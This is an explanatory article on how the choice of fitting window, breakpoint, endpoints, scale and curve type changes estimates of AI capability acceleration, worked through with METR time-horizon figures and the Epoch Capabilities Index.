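# How the choice of window and endpoints changes estimates of AI acceleration

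## What it means to say that AI progress is accelerating

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become more capable year after year. To find out whether the rate of improvement is also rising, researchers usually plot the test scores of a few dozen models against their release dates and fit a curve. Forecasts of what AI will do next often extend the same curves. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, concluded in November 2026 that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. The size of such an estimate, and sometimes whether it shows acceleration or slowdown, depends on which dates and models go into the fit.

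### Four models and two answers

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In a January 2026 table, METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (14 March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025), 121 minutes for o3 (16 April 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025). One way to check whether the horizon grew faster towards the end of this record is to split the record in two and compare the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, in each part. The number of doublings between two models is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their horizons, so going from 3.5 to 60 minutes takes log₂(60 / 3.5) = 4.1 doublings. Dividing the number of days between the two models' dates by the number of doublings gives the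 doubling time.

| Interval | Days | Horizon in minutes | Doublings | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 3.5 to 60 | 4.100 | 173.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 60 to 320 | 2.415 | 113.0 |
| GPT-4 to o3 | 764 | 3.5 to 121 | 5.112 | 149.5 |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 222 | 121 to 320 | 1.403 | 158.2 |

Splitting the data at Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a doubling time of about 174 days before the split and 113 after it, a 1.5-fold speedup. Splitting it at o3, released seven weeks later, gives about 150 days before and 158 after, a slight slowdown.

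This happens because the horizon doubled in only 51 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, and whichever side of the cut contains those 51 days looks faster. A line of constant doubling time from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 passes through about 92 minutes on the day of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release and about 116 on the day of o3's. A cut at a point below this line always yields a speed-up, and one above it always yields a slowdown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell well below the line, and o3 landed just above it.

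Measurement error alone could produce the difference. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, which includes the 92 minutes at which the speed-up would disappear. Errors partly cancel when two models are compared on the same tasks, so the ratio between them is somewhat less uncertain than the separate intervals suggest. The calculation also connects individual points instead of fitting a regression. A regression would use every model in the record, including those missing from the table above, so a single score would rarely matter as much, though it would still affect the fitted curve.

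### Where the scores come from

A trend plot shows each model as a dot, placed by release date and score. For time horizons, the score comes from a second, smaller fit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. METR then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that gives the probability of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which that probability is one half. It measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the model works on them. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less time, and it may fail at other kinds of work that take a person ten minutes.

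Long tasks matter most for any claim about recent acceleration, but the evidence is weakest for them. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them; the other lengths are estimates. In a note that METR (2026) published the same month, one of the method's main authors passes on a colleague's warning that systematic errors in the estimates for long tasks could lead to misjudging the acceleration of 2025. Overestimated lengths would raise the horizons of the newest models but not GPT-4's, and so bend the curve upwards. METR also regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on this suite. Its November 2026 update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

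The other score that recurs in this debate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with which the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number per model. A single benchmark cannot show a long trend. Weak models all score near 0% on it, strong ones all score near 100%, and models improve so quickly that they spend little time in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, therefore stitched about 40 benchmarks together. Their method assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

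expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. In examples from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, and about 35 points on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then shifts and stretches the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the estimates are made together, an old model's ECI score can change when new results for other models arrive.

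Many trend lines use only record models, those that scored higher than every model before them, because they are meant to measure how far the best systems have come. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 became a record model in November 2026, with an ECI of 174.

### Acceleration depends on the scale

The growth rate of a score is its slope over time. For the ECI that means points per year. For time horizons, researchers usually take the logarithm first and count doublings per year, and the doubling time is one divided by that number. If the doubling time has a constant value T, a horizon that starts at H₀ grows as

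H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/T), and so log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/T.

The second formula describes a straight line with slope 1/T. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

Acceleration is an increase in the growth rate over time, measured on a stated scale. The same progress can be accelerating on one scale and not on another. Suppose a horizon of 60 minutes doubles every four months, to 120, 240 and 480 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, each step is one doubling, so the growth rate is constant and progress is not accelerating. In raw minutes, the steps are 60, 120 and 240, so progress is accelerating. If the horizon instead gains 60 minutes every four months, growth is steady in minutes but slows with each step on the logarithmic scale.

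Across the four models, time horizon growth in minutes per day rises at both cuts, twelvefold at Claude 3.7 Sonnet and almost sixfold at o3. But any exponential would show a rise in growth per day, even if its doubling time never changed. To claim more than exponential growth, someone who says that time horizons are accelerating has to mean that the doubling time is shrinking.

ECI plots have an ordinary axis with evenly spaced points, so a straight line means a constant number of points per year. That linear growth can represent the same progress as exponential growth in METR's time horizon. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon when Epoch AI launched the index. At that rate, a steady 15 points a year corresponds to three doublings a year, or an eightfold increase in the horizon.

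A more serious difficulty is that ECI points have no natural unit. Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that looking for speed-ups in benchmark scores finds nothing real unless the scores have natural units, and that most do not. Only part of this problem affects estimates of acceleration, because the size of a point does not matter. If Epoch AI doubled the number of points between its two anchor models, every slope would double, and the ratio between the slopes before and after a suspected change would stay the same. Epoch AI also calls absolute slopes meaningless and interprets only relative changes in slope as faster or slower progress.

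Uneven spacing does not cancel, so comparing an early slope with a late one requires assuming that a step from 100 to 110 represents as much progress as a step from 140 to 150. Epoch AI holds that in theory it does. But the spacing comes from the logistic formula and from the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of that shape. *General capability*, an essay on the same problem, compares the index with IQ, where modelling assumptions also determine the size of the intervals.

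If a series of models gained exactly 5 points of ECI every four months, starting from 140, Epoch AI's formula would give them expected scores on ARC-AGI of about 25%, 48%, 72%, 88% and 95%. The index would show constant progress and the percentages a marked slowdown, though both would put the models in the same order. Changing the spacing of the axis can turn any series of records into a straight line, because records only go up. A comparison of speeds that held under every spacing would need two groups of models that crossed the same range of scores at different speeds, but the frontier crosses each range only once.

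The ECI can still help answer questions about acceleration, but a bend in it is evidence only to the extent that one trusts the logistic spacing. A matching bend in METR's time-horizon series does not settle the matter, because developers design benchmarks around what current models can almost do, so a change in the kind of test could distort both series at about the same time. Time horizons at least have a unit that means something outside the test, but that does not determine whether minutes or doublings are the right thing to count.

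### Four choices in a fit

Once the scale is settled, an estimate of acceleration still depends on four other choices. The same January table shows how three of them work.

A fitting window is the range of dates a fit covers, and its endpoints are the first and last data points in that range. The window in the example starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. If it started instead with the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, which METR puts at 3.6 minutes, the doubling time up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fall from 174 days to 117. The doubling time after Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 113 days, so the speed-up of 1.5 times would almost disappear. Nearly all of it came from the early plateau between the two versions of GPT-4. METR's regressions also depend on the starting date, with a doubling time of 196 days for data since 2019 and 89 days for data since 2024.

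The breakpoint is the date at which a piecewise fit, one made of separate segments, allows the growth rate to change. The speed-up ratio is the growth rate after the breakpoint divided by the rate before it. In the example, the ratio is 1.54 with a breakpoint at Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.94 with one at o3, and the choice between them was arbitrary. An analyst can instead choose the date that best fits the data, as Epoch AI does for the ECI, but searching for that date adds uncertainty to the estimate.

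The last data points matter because a recent segment is short and contains few models. In the January figures, dropping Claude Opus 4.5, so that the record ends with GPT-5 (7 August 2025, 214 minutes), increases the speed-up at Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 1.5 to 1.9 times. It also turns the slight slowdown at o3 into a slight speed-up, with a doubling time of about 150 days before o3 and 137 after it. This result depends on the version of the test, however. On METR's older task suite, which was in use when GPT-5 came out, GPT-4 scored 5.4 minutes, o3 94 and GPT-5 138. Those scores show a slowdown at o3, with the doubling time rising from about 185 days to 204.

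Estimates of acceleration also depend on the type of curve. A single exponential can't show acceleration because its growth rate is constant. With two exponential segments, all the acceleration happens on one day. Ho and colleagues test for a speed-up this way, though they add that a real one might be more gradual. A quadratic in the logarithm spreads the change evenly over the window, while a hyperbola has a doubling time that shrinks until the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a hyperbola or linear growth in minutes. That comparison did not include two of the four models in the example, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out later.

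## Why a quadratic fit to a short record is unstable

A quadratic is the simplest curve whose growth rate changes steadily, so fitting one is the most direct way to estimate acceleration. It describes the score y at time t, in years, as

y = a + bt + ct² + error.

A quadratic fit has the form y = a + bt + ct², where y is an ECI score or the logarithm of a time horizon and t is time in years. The coefficient c is the curvature. The growth rate at time t is b + 2ct, which rises by 2c every year, so the acceleration is 2c. Least squares chooses the a, b and c that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the data and the curve. Random scatter in the data causes errors in these estimates, and the error in c depends much more on the length of the fitting window than on the number of models in it.

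### How the error depends on the window

Take n scores, equally spaced over a window of length T, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ. The algebra is simplest if t counts from the middle of the window, from −T/2 to T/2. The coefficient b is then the growth rate at the midpoint, and its estimate is the same whether or not the fit includes a curved term. Both estimates are weighted sums of the scores:

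b = Σ tᵢyᵢ / Σ tᵢ² and c = Σ (tᵢ² − m)yᵢ / Σ (tᵢ² − m)²,

where m is the average of the tᵢ². When errors are independent, the variance of a weighted sum is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. This gives

Var(b) = σ² / Σ tᵢ² and Var(c) = σ² / Σ (tᵢ² − m)².

With many points, an average over the points is close to an average over the whole window. The average of t² is T²/12 and the average of t⁴ is T⁴/80, so the average of (t² − m)² is T⁴/80 − T⁴/144 = T⁴/180. Multiplying by n turns the averages into sums, and therefore

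Var(b) ≈ 12σ²/(nT²) and Var(c) ≈ 180σ²/(nT⁴).

The same formulas apply when estimating acceleration from noisy positions. Gould's *Analytic Study of Grid Star and Reference Star Selection* uses them to determine which stars are steady enough to serve as reference points for a space mission. It gives the variance of a star's estimated acceleration as 720σ²/(nT⁴), which is four times the variance of c because acceleration is 2c.

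If models arrive at a steady rate, halving the window also halves n. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, then grows by a factor of √(2 × 2²) ≈ 2.8 for the slope and √(2 × 2⁴) ≈ 5.7 for the curvature. The error grows more for the curvature because halving the window halves the rise produced by a given growth rate but quarters the sag produced by a given acceleration. The sag is the curve's distance below the straight line joining its two ends, and at the midpoint it equals the acceleration times T²/8. An acceleration of 1 point per year squared therefore produces a sag of 2 points in a four-year record and half a point in a two-year record. More data can make up for this in principle, but the shorter window would need 16 times as many models as the longer one.

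### An example with quarterly scores

Suppose that one score arrives every quarter and that the scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. The 2 points are an assumption, but a plausible one. METR's error bars have historically spanned about a factor of two in each direction, which would be a standard deviation of about 2.5 points at 5 ECI points per doubling.

For equally spaced scores the sum in the formula for Var(c) has an exact value,

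Σ (tᵢ² − m)² = d⁴n(n² − 1)(n² − 4)/180,

where d is the spacing, here 0.25 years. Four years contain 17 scores, counting both ends, and the sum is 30.28. The standard error of c is 2/√30.28 = 0.36, so that of the acceleration is about 0.73 points per year squared. Two years contain 9 scores. The sum falls to 1.203, and the standard error of the acceleration rises to about 3.65. This is a fivefold increase rather than 5.7-fold, because 9 is more than half of 17 and the large-n formulas are only approximate for so few points.

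A standard error of 3.65 makes the estimate nearly useless. Even if the researcher knew σ exactly, the 95% interval would extend 7.1 points per year squared in each direction. If the best estimate were a steady growth rate of 15 points a year, the interval would include both a rise from 8 to 22 over the two-year window and a fall from 22 to 8. With four years of data, the extremes would be a rise from 12 to 18 and a fall from 18 to 12.

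The uncertainty also affects estimates of the current rate of progress. In a quadratic fit, the growth rate on the last day of the window is b + cT, and for large n its standard error is four times that of a straight line's slope. In the two-year example, the standard error is 3.8 points a year, compared with 1.0 for the straight line.

### How much one score can move the curve

The leverage of a data point is the amount the fitted curve rises at that date if the point's score rises by one unit. The leverages of all n points add up to the number of coefficients in the fit, so the average is 2/n for a straight line and 3/n for a quadratic. A result in *On the stability and accuracy of least squares approximations* (Cohen, Davenport and Leviatan, 2011) implies that when the points are evenly spread, an end point has a leverage of about m²/n in a polynomial fit with m coefficients, or 4/n for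 a straight line and 9/n for a quadratic. The constant contributes 1 of the 9, the slope 3 and the curvature 5. A point in the middle of a quadratic fit has a leverage of only 2.25/n.

The last score has a leverage of 0.66 in a quadratic fit to 9 scores and 0.42 in a fit to 17. The approximation 9/n is too high for 9 scores, since it gives 1, which would mean that the curve always runs exactly through the last score. High leverage also makes errors hard to see. If the last of the 9 scores is 3 points too high, the end of the curve rises by about 2 points, and the remaining gap of about 1 point looks unremarkable on a plot.

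The same 3-point error has a larger effect on the estimated acceleration, adding about 0.5 points per year squared in the four-year window and about 2.9 in the two-year window. With a standard deviation of 2 points, about one score in seven or eight falls at least 3 points above or below the trend.

Each score's effect on the curvature is proportional to t² − m, which is positive near both ends of the window and negative in the middle, changing sign about 21% of the way in from each end. In the two-year example, a high value for any of the two oldest or two newest scores bends the curve upwards, and a high value for any of the five in between bends it downwards. A model that scores above the trend therefore increases the estimated acceleration when it comes out, then decreases it once newer models have moved it into the middle of the window, even if its score stays the same. The first score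 has the same weight as the last, so the choice of starting date can matter as much as the newest release.

### How the error grows beyond the data

Forecasts extend the curve past its last data point, where errors in the curvature matter most. At time t, the variance of a fitted quadratic is

σ² × [1/n + t²/Σ tᵢ² + (t² − m)²/Σ (tᵢ² − m)²].

The variance of a straight-line fit has only the first two terms, and the third grows with the fourth power of time. One window length after the last score, at t = 3T/2, the variance for large n is 28σ²/n for the straight line and 873σ²/n for the quadratic. The quadratic's standard error is therefore √(873/28) ≈ 5.6 times as large there, but only 1.5 times as large at the last score. Two curves can thus look equally reliable over the data and differ greatly in how well they predict. In the quarterly example, the fitted curve has the following standard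 errors, in points.

| Date | Line, 4 years of data | Quadratic, 4 years | Line, 2 years of data | Quadratic, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last score | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| One year later | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Two years later | 1.7 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 16.0 |

An error of 16 points is about a year's progress at 15 points a year. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the error is 3.2 doublings, or a factor of about nine in the predicted length of tasks.

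The straight line's standard error leaves out the error that comes from ignoring acceleration. If progress is accelerating, the line will forecast too little, and by an increasing amount. Its expected miss at time t is c(t² − m), where c is now the true curvature. The quadratic avoids this miss but adds (t² − m)² × Var(c) to the variance, where Var(c) is the variance of the estimated curvature. The squared miss and the added variance share the factor (t² − m)², so the straight line has the smaller expected squared error at every future date if c² is less than Var(c), or equivalently if the true acceleration is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. With two years of quarterly scores, the true acceleration would have to exceed 3.65 points per year squared for the quadratic to predict better on average. With four years, it would have to exceed only 0.73. Someone with a short record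 may therefore do best to forecast with a straight line even if they believe progress is accelerating, so a good forecast from the line is not evidence that the acceleration is zero.

### Uneven release dates

The four-year example has one score a quarter, but real models are released at irregular intervals. In METR's long series, only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 cover the years before 2023, while recent years contain many releases. The exact variance formula works for any set of dates, but the leverages change with the dates. If six of the nine scores from the first two years of the example are missing, leaving one a year, the standard error of the acceleration rises only from 0.73 to 0.84. But the leverage of the first score doubles, from 0.42 to 0.85, so the fitted curve passes almost through it.

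A textbook interval for this fit is correct only if the oldest score is as accurate as the rest. This is hard to check from the data, because the fitted curve passes close to the oldest score whatever its value. That score may be less accurate, since old models often need easier tests and may no longer be available in their original form. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had to replace GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with models that OpenAI described as equivalent in performance.

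The spread of the dates can also lower a quadratic's highest leverage. Cohen and colleagues' result implies that it falls to about 5/n if the points cluster towards both ends of the window in a particular pattern, but the points in AI records cluster towards only one end.

### Errors that models share

The variance formulas assume that each score's error is independent of the others. If errors are correlated, the variance of c needs a term for every pair of scores. The general expression, which *Metrology and 1/f noise* (2014) gives for fitted trends, is

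Var(c) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼRᵢⱼ,

where wᵢ is the weight of score i in the estimate and Rᵢⱼ is the covariance of the errors in scores i and j. The textbook formula keeps only the terms with i = j.

If each error in the four-year example had a correlation of 0.5 with the next, 0.25 with the one after that, and so on, the true standard error of the acceleration would rise from 0.73 to 1.0. Errors for consecutive models from one developer might be correlated like this because the models share training data and methods. A researcher who used the ordinary formula would report a standard error of about 0.6, because the fitted curve bends to follow runs of errors in the same direction, which leaves residuals that are smaller than the true errors. The confidence interval would be about 40% too narrow.

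Sea-level researchers have dealt with this problem for longer. Ignoring correlation over time can make the uncertainty of a trend look up to ten times too small, according to a technical note from the European Space Agency. In *Timescales for detecting a significant acceleration in sea level rise*, Haigh, Wahl and colleagues (2014) fitted quadratics to 12 sea-level series. Over the full records, only the three longest series had accelerations that differed significantly from zero. Two of them, New York and Brest, lost that significance when the fit started in 1880 or 1900. In the reconstruction of global sea level, the acceleration switched between positive and negative depending on the starting date for windows shorter than about 90 years. Haigh and colleagues add that large accelerations over short periods are real but come mainly from natural variability. A cluster of strong AI releases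 could likewise be real progress but a poor guide to the long-run trend.

A shared error that moves all scores by the same amount changes a but not b or c, so it doesn't distort the curve. This matters for time horizons, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises all the horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models, and concluded that the slope of the trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. They calculated their 95% interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs, but not models. The interval therefore shows how the estimate might vary with other tasks, but not with other models.

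Errors that affect only part of the record do more damage. If the two newest scores in the two-year example are both 3 points too high, the estimated acceleration rises by 3.6 points per year squared. METR (2026) corrected an error of this kind in March, when fixing a modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and because it fell mainly on the newest models, it did not cancel out in the acceleration estimate.

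Errors can also be concentrated in the middle of a series. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The revised horizons of some systems in this range fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. Because horizons rise over time, the affected systems are close together on the plot, so an error they share can look like a change in the speed of progress. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

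They also show that repeated runs contain less information than their number suggests. In 83% of cases, an AI's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas independent runs would have agreed about 60% of the time. An interval that treated every run as independent would therefore be too narrow. METR's resampling of whole tasks avoids this mistake. The task lengths are another source of shared error. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis relevant to fitting curves to the actual horizons, notes that its own intervals are too narrow because it treats those lengths as known.

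### Selecting only the records

Ho and colleagues estimate frontier growth using only models that set records, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits growth curves to the highest score so far on each of 14 benchmarks. This selection favours models whose scores happen to overstate their ability, because a model that scores low by chance can miss the record and drop out of the data.

If models are not improving and their scores are random draws from one distribution, the nth score is a record with probability 1/n (Franke, Wergen and Krug, 2010, *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*). Sixteen equally capable models would therefore produce 3.4 records on average. If the scores had normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the 16 would on average be 3.5 points above the models' true capability. The record line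 would rise by that much without any progress, and more than half of the rise would come within the first four models. This pattern bends the line downwards and can hide a real acceleration.

Faster releases have the opposite effect. Suppose developers go from releasing one model a quarter to releasing four equally capable ones, and the analyst keeps only the best score from each quarter. That score then rises by about 2.1 points through luck alone. If this happens in the last two quarters of the two-year example, it adds 2.5 points per year squared to the estimated acceleration. This calculation treats the scatter in scores as measurement error. To the extent that the scatter comes from real differences in capability, the rise reflects a better best model.

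Selecting only record scores also makes the standard errors less reliable. Each record has to beat the last, so the scores never fall, and their scatter understates the scatter among all models. The records aren't independent either. In simulations of series with a trend, Franke and colleagues found that one record generally makes another immediately afterwards less likely, because an unusually high score is harder for the next model to beat.

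These effects matter more when the average gain from one model to the next is small compared with the scatter in scores. If scores rise 15 points a year and one model comes out each quarter, each model is on average 3.75 points better than the previous one. About nine in ten then beat their predecessor despite errors of 2 points, so few models drop out. With 40 models a year, the average gain is less than 0.4 points, and many records are due to luck.

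## How the starting date and the newest scores change METR's doubling time

METR has published doubling times for the time horizon that range from about three to seven months. Most of this range comes from the starting date of the fit. Some of the rest comes from changes to the test tasks and from the newest models, whose scores are the least certain in the series.

### A seven-month trend and a faster one

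Kwa and colleagues first tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on tasks that take people at least a minute. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, they found that the horizon doubled about every six months. But only two of the models dated from 2023, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from these data would be robust. They therefore wrote 66 tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, which were easy enough to measure GPT-2, released in 2019. With the data extended back to 2019, the doubling time was 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

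In that version of the paper, from March 2025, a fit starting in 2023 gave a doubling time of 191 days, which Kwa and colleagues took as agreement with the long-run trend. In a later version that added o3, the fit from 2019 gave 207 days and the fit from 2023 gave 172. They now wrote that the recent trend might be faster, though the difference was still within the margin of error. They also found that o3 was above the long-run trend, with a p-value of 0.006. That result compares one model with a line, so it could reflect an unusually strong model as easily as a faster trend.

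The estimate for 2024 alone was even less stable. On the full set of tasks, the doubling time for that year's models was 104 days in the March version and 143 in the later one. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects, and got about 70 days. They attribute this short doubling time to errors in the time estimates for the easiest problems. Annotators had marked some problems as taking less than 15 minutes, which Kwa and colleagues converted to about 4 minutes, but four such problems took METR's testers 33 minutes on average.

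Weak models solve mostly easy problems, so underestimating how long these problems take lowers the oldest horizons and steepens the trend. On METR's tasks, the horizon rose from 8.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 39 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, which is a doubling every 180 days. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 1.2 to 51 minutes between the same two models, doubling every 73 days.

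Other tests do support a fast recent rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports doubling times of two to six months for science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates, while self-driving improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. A range of two to six months is too wide to determine the recent rate, and a fast rate is evidence of acceleration only if progress on the same test was slower before.

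### How much the starting date matters for a forecast

Kwa and colleagues used their trend to estimate when the horizon would reach one month of work, which they count as 167 hours. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, this takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later. The forecast therefore depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon.

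To see how uncertain the date was, they perturbed the data 10,000 times for each of several sources of error. They resampled the tasks, runs and models, and multiplied each task's length by a random factor based on the spread of human times. They also tried ten combinations of settings for the logistic fit, with and without giving less weight to groups of similar tasks. Together, these variations gave a central estimate of late 2029 and an 80% interval about two years wide. None deliberately changed the starting date, although resampling the models sometimes left out the earliest ones.

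In a separate forecast using only models from 2024 and 2025, Kwa and colleagues put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028. Changing the starting date moved the central estimate by roughly two years, about the full width of the other interval. They were much less confident in this forecast because it relied on only six models.

### Three averages over overlapping periods

In January 2026, METR replaced its test suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, and published doubling times for three starting dates on both suites. The last column converts the new figures into growth per year.

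| Fit starts in | Old suite, days (95% interval) | New suite, days (95% interval) | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17-fold |

The new figures show that growth was slower before 2024 than after it. They look like a sequence in which growth keeps getting faster, but they don't show whether it continued to speed up after 2024, because all three fits end with the same models and the longer windows contain the shorter ones.

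The way least squares averages growth makes this clearer. Let u run from 0 at the start of the window to 1 at its end, and let r(u) be the growth rate at that point. For many evenly spaced scores, the slope of the fitted line is

slope = ∫₀¹ 6u(1 − u) r(u) du.

The weight 6u(1 − u) is largest in the middle of the window and falls to zero at both ends. The last quarter of the window gets only 16% of the weight. A fit to data from January 2024 to November 2025 therefore mainly reflects growth around the start of 2025 and is a poor guide to growth at the end of the window.

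A single change in the growth rate can produce the whole pattern. Suppose the horizon doubled every 270 days until the end of 2023 and every 90 days from then on. A fit to evenly spaced scores up to November 2025 would give a doubling time of 195 days if it started in February 2019, 105 days if it started in March 2023, and 90 days if it started in January 2024. METR's actual figure for the 2023 window is longer than 105 days, partly because the horizon hardly rose between the two GPT-4 versions released that year.

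Separate periods are more informative, though each contains few models. In the January table, the horizon doubled every 137 days between o3 and GPT-5 and every 188 days between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both doubling times are longer than the 88.6-day average since 2024. The scores are too uncertain for these two figures to establish a slowdown, but the figures are not evidence that the doubling time was still shrinking in late 2025.

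The essay *METR Time Horizons* also interprets the January data as a single change in annual growth, from roughly threefold before 2024 to tenfold after it. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a large share of computing power. Tenfold annual growth means a doubling time of 110 days, which is between METR's estimates for the 2023 and 2024 starting dates.

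The interval for the 2023 window, 107 to 161 days, excludes the long-run estimate of 196.5 days, but this is not a significance test for acceleration. Like METR's earlier interval, it leaves out the uncertainty from having few models. It also treats the starting date as fixed. METR published no interval for the fit from 2024, which has the shortest window.

### New tasks moved both ends of the series

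The two columns of doubling times differ even though no AI system changed between them. METR added 73 tasks to the suite, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also moved its tests to different software. After these changes, the old models scored lower and most of the recent ones scored higher.

| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
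| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The number of doublings between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 5.7 to 6.5. About four-fifths of that increase came from a lower score for GPT-4, which was almost three years old by then, and the rest came from a higher score for Claude Opus 4.5.

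The same revision had almost no effect on the doubling time since 2019. METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it carried over their old scores. In this longer series, the GPT-4 models are near the middle of the window, where a score has little effect on the slope. Lowering their scores bent the series downward in the middle, and METR found that a straight line fitted slightly less well. In the series since 2023, the same two models are at the start, so lowering their scores makes the line steeper and the doubling time shorter.

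The fit from 2024 excludes both GPT-4 versions, yet its doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. The early scores in that window fell too. The horizon of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, dropped from about 9 minutes under the old setup to 5 under the new one. Part of this drop came from the change of software, since GPT-4o scored 6 minutes when METR ran the old tasks on the new software. For most models, METR attributes the differences between setups mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

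The old and new estimates are not fully comparable. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, because some were no longer available and others had never been close to the frontier. It also thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends. METR considers the new suite better overall. Even so, re-measuring the same period raised the estimated growth rate since 2024 by 23%.

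Errors of this kind matter somewhat less over a long record. In METR's January note on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa argues that errors in task length hardly affect the long-run doubling time because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000. GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds, so the series contains about 13 doublings up to Claude Opus 4.5, and overestimating the newest horizon by a factor of two would add 8% to that number. The same error would add 17% to a series starting from GPT-4o, which contains 6 doublings, and 41% to one starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

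### The newest scores are the least certain

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5, and METR first estimated its time horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March 2026, Alexander Barry examined the effect of modelling choices in a note for METR, and METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. The correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours (a 17% drop). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from about 5.3 hours to 4.9 (an 8% drop), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Even after the correction, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice Claude Opus 4.5's, which implies a doubling time of 57 days.

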